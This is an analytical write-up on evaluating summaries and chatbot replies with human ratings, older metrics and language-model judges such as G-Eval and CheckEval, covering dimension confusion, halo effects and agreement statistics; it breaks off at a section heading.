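- Relevance is about selection. The summary should contain the important points and leave out the rest.

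Five of the eight raters were crowd workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The other three were experts, two of whom had written conference papers on summarisation and one a thesis. The two groups often gave very different scores, as in these three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace:

| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
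|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and complete | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Unclear pronouns, wrong facts | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Correct, but repeats words and phrases | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

A reader could tell from the experts' scores what is wrong with each summary, but the crowd's scores vary much less. The third summary contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", and the crowd workers marked it down for consistency although nothing in it was false. Over the whole dataset, the correlation between a summary's average crowd score and its average expert score was close to 0. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers formed an overall impression of a summary and let it influence all four ratings, which psychologists call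 the halo effect.

The crowd workers nevertheless agreed with one another slightly more than the experts did at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 against 0.41. The experts then reviewed the summaries on which their scores were far apart, seeing one another's ratings and discussing the differences, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Researchers who use SummEval normally treat these revised ratings as correct. But three new experts working alone would probably agree less, because 0.71 measures agreement after discussion.

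The ratings for consistency and fluency are also bunched at the top of the scale. Most systems averaged above 4.8 for consistency and above 4.7 for fluency, while their averages for coherence ranged from 2.28 to 4.18. When nearly every summary gets a 5, there is little ranking for an automatic score to reproduce. *HypoEval* (2025), a later method that also uses judge models, did worse on consistency and fluency, possibly for this reason.

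### What the older metrics picked up

Fabbri and colleagues used the expert ratings to test the automatic metrics of the time. They compared each summary with 11 reference summaries and calculated Kendall's τ at system level. These are some of the results, along with one for a simple measure of how long the passages are that a summary copies from the article:

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
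|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| METEOR (shared words, stems and synonyms) | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| CHRF (shared strings of characters) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

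Coherence was the hardest dimension for most metrics, which makes sense because counting shared words reveals little about how one sentence leads to the next. The high figures for consistency are more surprising, because ROUGE and METEOR don't check facts. Neither does the measure of copied text, which did better than nearly every metric in the study.

Copying explains the high consistency and fluency scores. A model that lifts whole sentences from an article rarely contradicts it, and the sentences are usually fluent because a journalist wrote them. The LEAD-3 baseline, which takes the first three sentences of the article, averaged 4.98 for consistency and had the highest fluency score of any system. A metric could therefore rank these systems accurately on consistency by detecting how much they copied, but it would be of little use for models that write in their own words.

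### Topical-Chat and UniEval

Summaries are a narrow test, so researchers often add a second dataset with ratings of dialogue. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) collected human ratings of chatbot replies in Topical-Chat, a set of conversations in which each reply should draw on a given fact. Later studies use 60 of these conversations with six replies each, and four dimensions: naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses the fact). Mehri and Eskenazi's metric, also called USR, had a correlation of 0.42 with the human ratings on single replies and 1.0 at the system level, where a perfect correlation is easier to get because there were few systems to rank.

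Before judge models became common, the best automatic scores for individual dimensions came from models trained for the purpose. UniEval, introduced in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022), turns evaluation into question answering. A fairly small language model receives the text with a question about one dimension, and its answer determines the score. To score another dimension, the user changes the question. The training data was synthetic and noisy. Scoring four dimensions separately gives more detail than a single score, but the paper acknowledges that UniEval is a black box, since it is unclear how the model arrives at a score.

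### How G-Eval produces a score

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, replaced the trained evaluator with a general language model and a prompt. To score the coherence of a summary, their method works as follows:

1. The researchers write a short description of the task and add the definition of coherence, which they took from SummEval.
2. They add the heading "Evaluation Steps" and let the model write the steps itself. For coherence, it wrote three: find the article's key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and choose a score.
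3. The model receives all of this together with the article, the summary and a form that ends with the word "Coherence" and a blank.
4. The model fills in the blank with a number from 1 to 5. The final score is an average of the five possible numbers, weighted by how probable the model finds each of them.

To score fluency, the researchers start again with a new prompt, so each summary in SummEval needs four separate evaluations.

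The weighting is there because language models usually answer with a whole number, and often with the same one. If most summaries get a 3, the scores can't put them in order. The formula is

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

where p(3), for example, is the probability that the model writes a 3. OpenAI did not reveal these probabilities for GPT-4, so Liu and colleagues asked it the same question 20 times and used the share of answers instead. Suppose it answers like this for two summaries:

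| | Twos | Threes | Fours | Most common answer | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 1 | 14 | 5 | 3 | (2 + 42 + 20) / 20 = 3.2 |
| Summary B | 5 | 14 | 1 | 3 | (10 + 42 + 4) / 20 = 2.8 |

Both summaries would most often get a 3, but A has a higher weighted score than B. Weighting can't correct an error that the model makes consistently, because if all 20 answers give the same wrong score, the weighted score will be wrong too.

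### How well the scores match the experts'

Liu and colleagues report Spearman correlations with SummEval's expert ratings at item level, where correlations are usually much lower than at system level. The last four rows of this table all use GPT-4, and three of them leave out part of the method:

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
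| UniEval | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Bare request for a score | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| G-Eval without the steps | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| G-Eval without weighting | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| G-Eval, complete | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 had the highest average of any method tested, and it needs no training data or reference summaries. The paper describes its lead as a large margin, which is fair for relevance, but G-Eval was only 0.007 ahead of UniEval on coherence.

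The choice of model mattered far more than the procedure. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the average by 0.11. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 for a score, it did as well as UniEval, and adding the definitions, steps and instructions raised its average by less than 0.04. With GPT-3.5, the full procedure did worse than UniEval on every dimension.

The generated steps and the weighting each raised the average by about 0.01. The weighting appeared to do harm when measured by Kendall's τ, which averaged 0.42 with it and 0.45 without it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties, which are common in unweighted scores and which their version of τ doesn't count as errors.

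A finer scale may achieve the same thing with less computation. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) also tested GPT-4 on SummEval in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. On a scale from 1 to 5, averaging ten answers raised Kendall's τ from 0.34 to 0.40. On a scale from 1 to 10, a single answer reached 0.43, and averaging ten lowered it to 0.39. The averaged answers came from a setting that makes the model's output more random, which may have cancelled out the benefit of averaging.

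Having the model analyse each summary before scoring it seems to help more than giving it a fixed list of steps. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found that GPT-3.5's average Pearson correlation with the experts rose from 0.40 to 0.52 when it wrote an analysis first. G-Eval has the model return only a score, so users get no explanation of why a summary received, for example, 2.8 for coherence.

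On Topical-Chat, G-Eval's lead over UniEval depends on the correlation coefficient. Using GPT-4, G-Eval had an average Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.59, against 0.42 for UniEval. Their average Pearson correlations were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.55, and UniEval's were slightly higher for coherence and groundedness. G-Eval did as well with GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4 on this dataset.

G-Eval became a common baseline for later methods, including CheckEval, which uses yes/no questions. Small judge models can now match G-Eval's results. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on SummEval, and Microsoft's Phi-4 reached Spearman correlations of 0.62 for coherence, 0.56 for consistency, 0.42 for fluency and 0.48 for relevance. Fluency was the weakest dimension for most models tested.

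### Does a coherence score measure coherence?

A correlation of 0.58 with human ratings of coherence doesn't prove that G-Eval measures coherence, since its scores could match those ratings by tracking another dimension. All four of its scores might even reflect overall quality, in which case they would provide no more information than a single score.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) borrows a check for this from educational testing. Two raters' scores for the same dimension should correlate strongly, and much more than one rater's scores for two different dimensions. If both correlations are equally high, the scores depend more on the rater than on the dimension they are supposed to measure.

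Some correlation between dimensions is natural, because a bad writer tends to be bad at several things. Stureborg and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.32 between coherence and consistency in SummEval's expert ratings of individual summaries. Correlations are higher when the ratings are averaged for each system. The averages published by Fabbri and colleagues give a correlation of 0.49 between coherence and consistency, 0.85 between coherence and relevance, and 0.97 between consistency and fluency. The last figure is mostly due to two weak systems that did badly on both.

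Even when the correlations are this high, a profile can still be informative about a particular system. GPT-2, for example, wrote fairly coherent summaries with a lot of wrong facts. It scored 3.63 for coherence, which was above the average system, but its 3.40 for consistency was the second lowest.

Human ratings can also fail Xiao and colleagues' check. They report that the human scores in their own study of summarisation metrics didn't fully separate the dimensions, and the ratings from SummEval's crowd workers had the same problem. The experts' ratings are therefore a useful standard for judge models, but not proof of how separate the four dimensions are.

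Hu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to score the summaries in SummEval. Most of the correlations between its scores for different dimensions were clearly higher than the same correlations in the experts' ratings. In some cases, its scores for one dimension matched the experts' ratings of another dimension better than their ratings of the same one. GPT-4 agreed better with the experts overall, with an average Pearson correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.52 for GPT-3.5, but it seemed to mix up the dimensions even more.

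G-Eval's prompts may be part of the problem. The steps the model wrote for coherence include checking whether the summary covers the article's key points, which SummEval counts as relevance. The paper's worked example is a football story about Paul Merson's row with Andros Townsend, a player who had come on with seven minutes left. The summary mistakenly has Merson coming on instead. G-Eval gave it 2.59 for coherence, and it's hard to tell how much of that low score is due to the factual error.

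### Damaging one dimension at a time

Correlations alone can't show whether a judge confuses dimensions, since a text may be good or bad on several at once. So Hu and colleagues took 1,000 good texts and damaged each one in 18 ways, with every change meant to worsen a particular aspect of quality. For example, they swapped sentences to hurt coherence and added spelling mistakes to hurt grammar. They then asked the judge models to score the original and damaged texts on 11 aspects from 1 to 5. Forty annotators checked a sample of the changes and judged which aspects should get worse. When given detailed definitions, they matched the researchers' expectations in 94% of cases.

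This is how far GPT-3.5's scores fell, out of a possible 4 points:

| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences swapped | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 |

GPT-3.5 barely lowered its scores when sentences were swapped, even its scores for coherence. When facts were wrong, it took off nearly 4 points for contradicting the source, but also almost 3 for grammar. One of the altered texts said that a man's friend considered Apple the best brand of tablet, when in the original the friend preferred other brands. The new sentence is grammatical and just as simple as the old one. Someone using these scores to find out what was wrong with the text would conclude that it was flawed in every respect.

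The judge did better on spelling mistakes. Its scores for grammar and fluency fell most, as they should, but its scores for coherence and non-contradiction also fell by more than a point.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting damage but worse at ignoring damage unrelated to the aspect being rated. Prometheus, an open model trained specifically to evaluate texts, barely distinguished between the aspects.

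Hu and colleagues tried several remedies, with little success. GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same whether they gave it a detailed definition, a list describing each score, or just the name of the aspect. Telling it to consider only the given criterion improved results slightly and inconsistently. Having the judge list the relevant errors before scoring, or review its own evaluation afterwards, did not work reliably either. The models seem to lower scores for grammatical and factual errors regardless of the criterion in the prompt.

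These were deliberate errors in short, otherwise good texts, and a real summary rarely has only one fault. The experiment shows that the judges had trouble rating one dimension separately from the others, but the effect could be smaller in ordinary use.

### Carry-over when one prompt asks for every score

G-Eval uses a separate prompt for each dimension. Asking for all the scores in one prompt takes less compute, but the scores the model has already written can influence the next ones. Stureborg and colleagues call this an anchoring effect.

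In one experiment, GPT-4 rated SummEval's summaries from 1 to 10 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single answer. Its scores for coherence and consistency were nearly redundant, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the human ratings.

Two things besides carry-over may contribute to this gap. The human ratings of consistency are mostly 4s and 5s, which tends to lower their correlation with any other scores. A judge that confuses the dimensions would also give them similar scores even if it rated each one in a separate prompt.

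A second experiment tests carry-over more directly. The researchers had GPT-3.5 score all four dimensions in one answer and varied the position of coherence. Kendall's τ between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth. Agreement was lower when coherence came later, but the drop was small, so carry-over may account for only part of the 0.98.

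### Newer judge models

Language models still confused these dimensions in similar tests in 2026. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.3 70B was asked to rate only the relevance of a summary. Its response described the summary as "somewhat disjointed" and lacking a clear narrative flow, which is a matter of coherence.

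Li and Chaturvedi measure the problem without damaging any texts. Suppose people gave two summaries a 3 for relevance, but rated the first as middling on the other dimensions and the second as excellent. A judge that lets coherence and fluency affect its relevance score will score the first summary about right and the second too high. So the researchers split the texts with each human score into two halves, according to how much the rating for the target dimension differs from the ratings for the others. Their measure, CorrGap, is the difference in the judge's correlation with human ratings between the two halves. A judge whose score for one dimension isn't affected by the others should have a CorrGap near zero.

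A test of the measure compared two ways of scoring consistency in SummEval. One, FactScore, breaks a summary into individual facts and checks each against the article, so style should hardly affect the score. In the other, a judge model analyses the summary and then rates it.

| Model | CorrGap with FactScore | CorrGap with analysis and rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.06 | 0.12 |
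| Qwen3 32B | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Only the gaps in the right-hand column were statistically significant. This comparison also gives some evidence that rating errors alone don't explain the larger gaps. Texts with an odd mix of human ratings may include more of these errors, which would lower any method's correlation, but FactScore was compared with the same ratings and had only a small gap.

The researchers then tested a wider range of judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on SummEval, Topical-Chat and two other datasets. They found significant gaps in most settings and call the dependence between dimensions pervasive. These judges are small or mid-sized, so the largest models may do better. Li and Chaturvedi reduced the dependence by having the judge edit its written analysis before scoring the text again. The same model deletes the remarks that belong to other dimensions, one dimension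 at a time, and bases the new score on what is left. This method did better than the alternatives they tried.

Judge models look better in essay marking, mainly because people are not very good at separating dimensions either. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 judges, including several versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus. The study measures halo as the correlation that remains between a rater's marks for different aspects of an essay after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality and the rater's strictness.

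On one set of English essays, the judges' median halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two trained human raters. On another set, the judges' median was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. An earlier comparison in the same study, between judges marking Portuguese essays and people marking English ones, had found more halo in the judges. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether judges or people show more halo, because the measure varies considerably with the choice of essays and raters.

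In Sunkavalli's clearest result, the median halo of six of the cheaper judges fell from 0.31 when they marked all five aspects of the Portuguese essays together to 0.16 when they marked each aspect in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges assess one criterion at a time in the main experiments, to avoid halo effects. Separate calls prevent one score from influencing the next, but coherence can still affect a judge's relevance rating, as Hu and colleagues found with judges that scored one aspect at a time.

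Judge models seem to distinguish the dimensions better internally than in the scores they give. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate SummEval's summaries using G-Eval's form and weighted scores, rounding the scores to whole numbers. They also recorded the models' internal activity just before each rating and used a sparse autoencoder to break it down into separate signals. For each dimension, a different set of a few dozen signals tracked the experts' ratings.

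The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from those signals. For Gemma 3, this is how well the judge's own scores and the classifier's predictions agreed with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha on 320 summaries that the classifier had not seen:

| | Gemma 3's own score | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 |
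| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The classifier had an advantage because it learned how the experts use the scale from 1,280 of their ratings, while the judge had seen none. This matters most for fluency, because SummEval's summaries are all in lower case and the judge was prompted to look for formatting problems. A judge that took points off every summary for missing capitals would score far below the experts, who gave mostly 5s, and alpha can turn negative when two raters use different parts of the scale. Gemma 3 may therefore have ranked the summaries by fluency reasonably well, even though its unadjusted scores were useless.

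### Which dimensions favour machine-written text

Liu and colleagues also worried that a judge model would give higher scores to texts by models like itself. They tested this on news summaries by freelance writers and GPT-3.5 that people had compared in an earlier study. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score, even in the group where people had preferred the human-written ones. The difference was less than a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The people had also hardly agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.07, so their preferences are an unreliable standard.

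Those averages don't show whether the bias is stronger on some dimensions than on others. Stureborg and colleagues provide a breakdown for a related bias, towards text that a language model finds easy to predict. They calculated the average perplexity of the SummEval summaries that received each score, where a lower figure means more predictable text. These are the averages for summaries with a score of 2 and with a score of 5:

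| Dimension | GPT-4's scores: 2 → 5 | Experts' scores: 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 → 5.34 | 6.80 → 6.36 |
| Relevance | 7.53 → 5.51 | 7.14 → 6.26 |
| Consistency | 7.61 → 6.06 | 7.42 → 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 → 6.01 | 7.71 → 6.39 |

GPT-4 and the experts both tended to give more predictable summaries higher fluency scores, as expected, since well-formed sentences are more predictable. On coherence, the experts' scores had little to do with predictability, but the summaries GPT-4 rated highest were far more predictable than those it rated lowest. This is only indirect evidence of self-preference, because the summaries came from SummEval's older systems rather than GPT-4. But a model can usually predict its own writing easily, so a judge biased towards predictable text would probably favour its own texts most on coherence and relevance, and least on fluency.

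## CheckEval: replacing a rating with yes/no questions

G-Eval's scores come without an explanation, and another judge model might well score the same summary differently. Lee et al. attribute both problems to the rating task, because a dimension like coherence covers several qualities and nothing defines the difference between a 3 and a 4. Their method, CheckEval, instead asks the judge a fixed list of yes/no questions about each dimension.

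### From three questions to 23

People do the first stage by hand. For each dimension, they choose sub-dimensions that fit the dataset's own definition and write seed questions for them, worded so that "yes" always means better. Coherence in SummEval has three:

| Sub-dimension | Seed question |
|---|---|
| Topic maintenance | Does the summary stay on the central topic? |
| Logical flow | Is the information in a logical order? |
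| Consistent point of view | Does the point of view match the source's? |

Lee et al. don't leave this stage to language models, because the models tended to mix up the dimensions, for example coherence and fluency.

In the second stage, GPT-4o adds questions in two ways. Diversification looks at the same dimension from new angles, and elaboration goes into more detail. If the seed question is whether all the words are spelled correctly, diversification might add a question about incomplete sentences, and elaboration one about the spelling of names. GPT-4o then filters the whole list, removing questions that repeat others, belong to another dimension, or have a "yes" that doesn't mean better. These are the numbers for SummEval:

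| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed questions | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Added by diversification | 7 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Added by elaboration | 13 | 14 | 24 | 21 |
| Removed by the filter | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Final checklist | 23 | 29 | 35 | 26 |

In the third stage, a judge model reads the article, the summary and the definition of the dimension, then answers the questions in one batch per sub-dimension. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so a summary that gets 18 "yes" answers to the 23 coherence questions scores 0.78. In a pilot, asking each question separately made no noticeable difference. Scoring all 1,600 summaries cost about $66 with GPT-4 Turbo and $1.30 with GPT-4o mini.

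CheckEval weights every question equally, so a sub-dimension counts for more if GPT-4o happened to write more questions about it, although nobody decided that it was more important.

The checklists don't fully separate the dimensions either. One seed question for relevance is whether the summary maintains the main topic of the source, which is almost the same as the coherence question about topic. A summary that drifts off topic will therefore lose points on both dimensions, even if the judge answers carefully.

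### What one "no" reveals

Lee et al. illustrate the scoring with a chatbot's reply from Topical-Chat. Two people are discussing concerts, and one has just mentioned a Foo Fighters show so loud that earthquake monitors picked it up. The chatbot also has a fact to work with, which is that a 2002 concert by the band Creed was so bad that four people in the audience sued. Its reply is that it has heard that before and thinks "it was really cool". The judge answers eight questions about how natural this reply is:

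| Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it avoid needless repetition? | Yes |
| Does each sentence relate to the topic? | No |
| Is the overall message clear? | Yes |
| Does each sentence have a clear meaning? | Yes |
| Is the tone consistent? | Yes |
| Does it avoid jargon and complex words? | Yes |
| Is it free of major grammatical errors? | Yes |
| Is it free of ambiguous terms? | Yes |

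The score is 7/8, or 0.88. The chatbot's developer can see from the single "no" that the judge objected to how the reply fits the conversation and passed its grammar and wording. The developer still has to work out which part of the reply is off topic and why.

The list also lets readers question the judge's other answers, which they would have no reason to do if they saw only the score of 0.88. For example, the "yes" for avoiding ambiguous terms is doubtful because "it" in the reply could refer to either the Foo Fighters concert or the Creed one.

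The human raters gave the reply 3 out of 3 for naturalness. Either they didn't mind the fault the judge found, or it isn't a fault. Staying on topic is also closer to coherence than to naturalness, so the question may be on the wrong checklist.

G-Eval gave the reply a 2. Lee et al. convert this to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, far from the human raters' 1.0. Their conversion assumes ratings from 1 to 5, but elsewhere they give the scale for naturalness as 1 to 3, on which a 2 would be 0.5. CheckEval's score is closer to the human rating with either conversion. The example is simpler than a real evaluation, since the full naturalness checklist has 28 questions.

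### Weak judges gained most

Lee et al. tested CheckEval with 12 judge models from 2024, ranging from small open models to GPT-4 Turbo. They ran G-Eval on the same models, but took a single score for each text without the original method's probability weighting. This probably handicapped G-Eval only slightly, because the weighting raised its average Spearman correlation on SummEval by about 0.01 in the original experiments. When they averaged three of Mistral-Large's answers per reply on Topical-Chat, its correlation stayed at 0.64.

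These are item-level Spearman correlations with SummEval's expert ratings, averaged over the four dimensions:

| Judge | G-Eval | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Mean of all 12 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Variance across the 12 | 0.0100 | 0.0019 |

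The variances correspond to standard deviations of 0.10 for G-Eval and 0.04 for CheckEval, so the choice of judge matters much less with CheckEval. But the average gain of 0.08 doesn't reliably predict what any one judge would gain, because the first three models in the table account for almost two-thirds of the total and the other nine gained 0.04 on average. GPT-4o's result with G-Eval is also oddly low, below that of GPT-4o mini, so the prompt may have suited it badly.

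Someone who already has a good judge would gain little accuracy from a checklist. Mistral-Large did almost as well with SEEval (0.54), a method that has the judge write a short explanation before giving an ordinary rating, as it did with CheckEval. But CheckEval was more dependable across models, since SEEval averaged only 0.41 over the 12 judges.

Some of CheckEval's advantage may come from its finer scale. A 1-to-5 rating has five possible values, while a checklist of 23 questions has 24, so fewer summaries tie. Stureborg et al. found that GPT-4 agreed better with the experts when it rated from 1 to 10. Lee et al. did not compare CheckEval with a finer rating scale, so their results don't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of more possible scores.

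### Relevance often got worse

The averages over four dimensions hide large differences between them. Averaging the results for the 12 judges on each dimension gives:

| Dimension | G-Eval | CheckEval | Judges that did better with CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 | 0.57 | 12 of 12 |
| Consistency | 0.48 | 0.51 | 5 of 12 |
| Fluency | 0.23 | 0.39 | 11 of 12 |
| Relevance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3 of 12 |

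The mean for relevance is unchanged only because three judges that had done badly with G-Eval improved. The other nine got worse, including GPT-4 Turbo, which fell from 0.51 to 0.42. For consistency, most judges did slightly worse on SummEval, but nine of the 12 did better on QAGS, a dataset of summaries that covers only factual consistency.

The seed questions may explain the result for relevance. Relevance means picking out the important points, but two of the five seed questions are about vocabulary, asking whether the summary uses the source's terminology and key terms. A summary could pass both and still miss the article's main point.

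Something similar may have happened with groundedness in Topical-Chat. The seed questions ask whether the reply answers the previous remark, adds something new, uses information from the conversation and avoids contradicting it. None asks directly whether the reply uses the supplied fact, which is what groundedness is meant to measure. Half of the judges did worse on groundedness with CheckEval, including all three large open models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

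Relevance was still the weakest dimension with a newer judge. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) rebuilt CheckEval with GPT-5 mini writing the questions and GPT-5 answering them, and tested it on 100 SummEval summaries. The Pearson correlations were 0.81 for fluency, 0.71 for consistency, 0.69 for coherence and 0.54 for relevance. These figures aren't comparable with the averages above, which use a different coefficient and all 1,600 summaries. A checklist built from the thoughts that people and models express while evaluating texts did somewhat better on relevance, at 0.61. That suggests the choice of questions matters, although 100 summaries are too few to be sure.

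The questions GPT-4o added contributed less than the human-written seed questions. The seed questions alone, 15 across the four dimensions, reached an average correlation of 0.46 on SummEval, compared with 0.40 for G-Eval and 0.48 for the full checklists of 113 questions. The filter raised the correlation only from 0.479 to 0.482. For someone building a checklist, writing a few careful questions for each dimension is therefore a better use of effort than developing a procedure to generate many.

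Lee et al. also tried giving the questions different weights. They used 20% of the SummEval data to learn how much each answer should count in predicting the experts' rating, and repeated this with five random samples. Only two of the 12 judges improved. Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.42 to 0.46, but Mistral-Large fell from 0.55 to 0.53. One likely reason is that several questions nearly always get the same answer, which makes it hard to tell from a small sample which of them should get the weight. Lee et al. kept the equal weights.

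### Texts and raters that don't suit a checklist

CheckEval was less reliable on poor texts. Lee et al. split the texts by human rating, counting 3 or more out of 5 as good. For fluency in the good summaries, CheckEval's average correlation was 0.34, against 0.16 for G-Eval. Among the poor texts, G-Eval did better on the fluency of summaries and the groundedness of replies.

For groundedness, the likely cause is that a very weak reply and a slightly better one both fail almost every question, so they get nearly the same low score. A rating scale can give them different scores.

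Lee et al. suspect that the expert raters didn't follow their written instructions for fluency. The experts seem to have cared more about whether a summary was easy to read than about the formal errors listed in SummEval's definition. If so, scores from a checklist that follows the definition closely will differ from theirs.

One of CheckEval's seed questions is whether capitalisation is correct throughout. A judge that takes this literally would answer "no" for every one of SummEval's lower-case summaries, which would lower every score without affecting the ranking. In Zhou and Tan's test, fluency had the highest correlation of the four dimensions, yet the scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.83 points after conversion to a 1-to-5 scale. Anyone who sets a pass mark, such as 80% "yes" answers, should first check it against human ratings.

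Long texts are hard to judge with yes/no questions because their quality can vary from one part to the next. If the first half of a report is clear and the second half is confusing, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to whether the report is clear. Lee et al. expect this to matter for texts two or three times as long as the ones they tested.

### How much did agreement really rise?

Lee et al. emphasize inter-evaluator agreement more than correlation with human ratings. Their main figure is an average gain of 0.45, which matches the average rise in Krippendorff's alpha over two datasets and six groups of judges, such as the large models or the three GPT models. With all 12 judges in one group, alpha rose by 0.39 on each dataset.

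They also report Fleiss' kappa, and by that measure the improvement is much smaller:

| Dataset and judges | Alpha: G-Eval | Alpha: CheckEval | Kappa: G-Eval | Kappa: CheckEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, all 12 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| SummEval, large models | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Topical-Chat, all 12 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Topical-Chat, large models | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
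| Topical-Chat, GPT models | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Topical-Chat, small models | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The gain in kappa, averaged over the same groups and datasets, is 0.23, about half the headline figure. On Topical-Chat it averages only 0.10.

A more basic difficulty is that it's unclear what the judges were agreeing on. A G-Eval judge gives a summary one rating per dimension, while a CheckEval judge gives 23 to 35 separate answers and one final score, so agreement could refer to the answers or the final score. Lee et al. don't specify which they used, but their numbers suggest it was the separate answers.

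Lee et al. almost certainly measured agreement on the yes/no answers, pooling all the questions about a dimension, because CheckEval's alpha and kappa are practically identical everywhere. Alpha can weight disagreements by their size, and the software package *krippendorffsalpha* offers several distance measures for doing so. With only two possible answers, every disagreement is the same size, so the choice of distance doesn't matter and the two coefficients almost coincide. They would normally differ if agreement were measured on final scores such as 0.78 and 0.83.

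Pooling can produce high agreement between judges who agree about nothing that matters. In this invented example, two judges answer two questions about the same ten summaries:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all sentences complete? | "No" only for summary 3 | "No" only for summary 7 | 8 of 10 | −0.11 |
| Is the capitalisation correct? | "Yes" only for summary 2 | "Yes" only for summary 9 | 8 of 10 | −0.11 |
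| Both questions pooled | 10 "yes", 10 "no" | 10 "yes", 10 "no" | 16 of 20 | 0.60 |

On each question, each judge gives the usual answer 90% of the time. Chance would produce 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement, so their 80% is slightly worse than chance. In the pooled data, each judge says "yes" half the time, so chance agreement drops to 50%. The same 80% agreement now gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

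The two judges agree that most summaries have complete sentences and bad capitalisation, but they never agree on which summaries are the exceptions. The correlation between their final scores is exactly 0, so their rankings of the ten summaries would be unrelated, despite a respectable kappa.

CheckEval's questions probably differ in how often they get a "yes", so pooling may have raised its agreement figures. This doesn't apply to G-Eval, which uses one rating per dimension. The published figures don't show how much of CheckEval's gain comes from pooling.

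The paper's comparison with human raters has a similar flaw. Lee et al. describe the large models' 0.67 on SummEval as comparable to the roughly 0.7 among human raters. But the human figure is for 1-to-5 ratings that the experts revised after seeing one another's scores, while the models' figure is for yes/no answers.

### The reply with two-valued ratings

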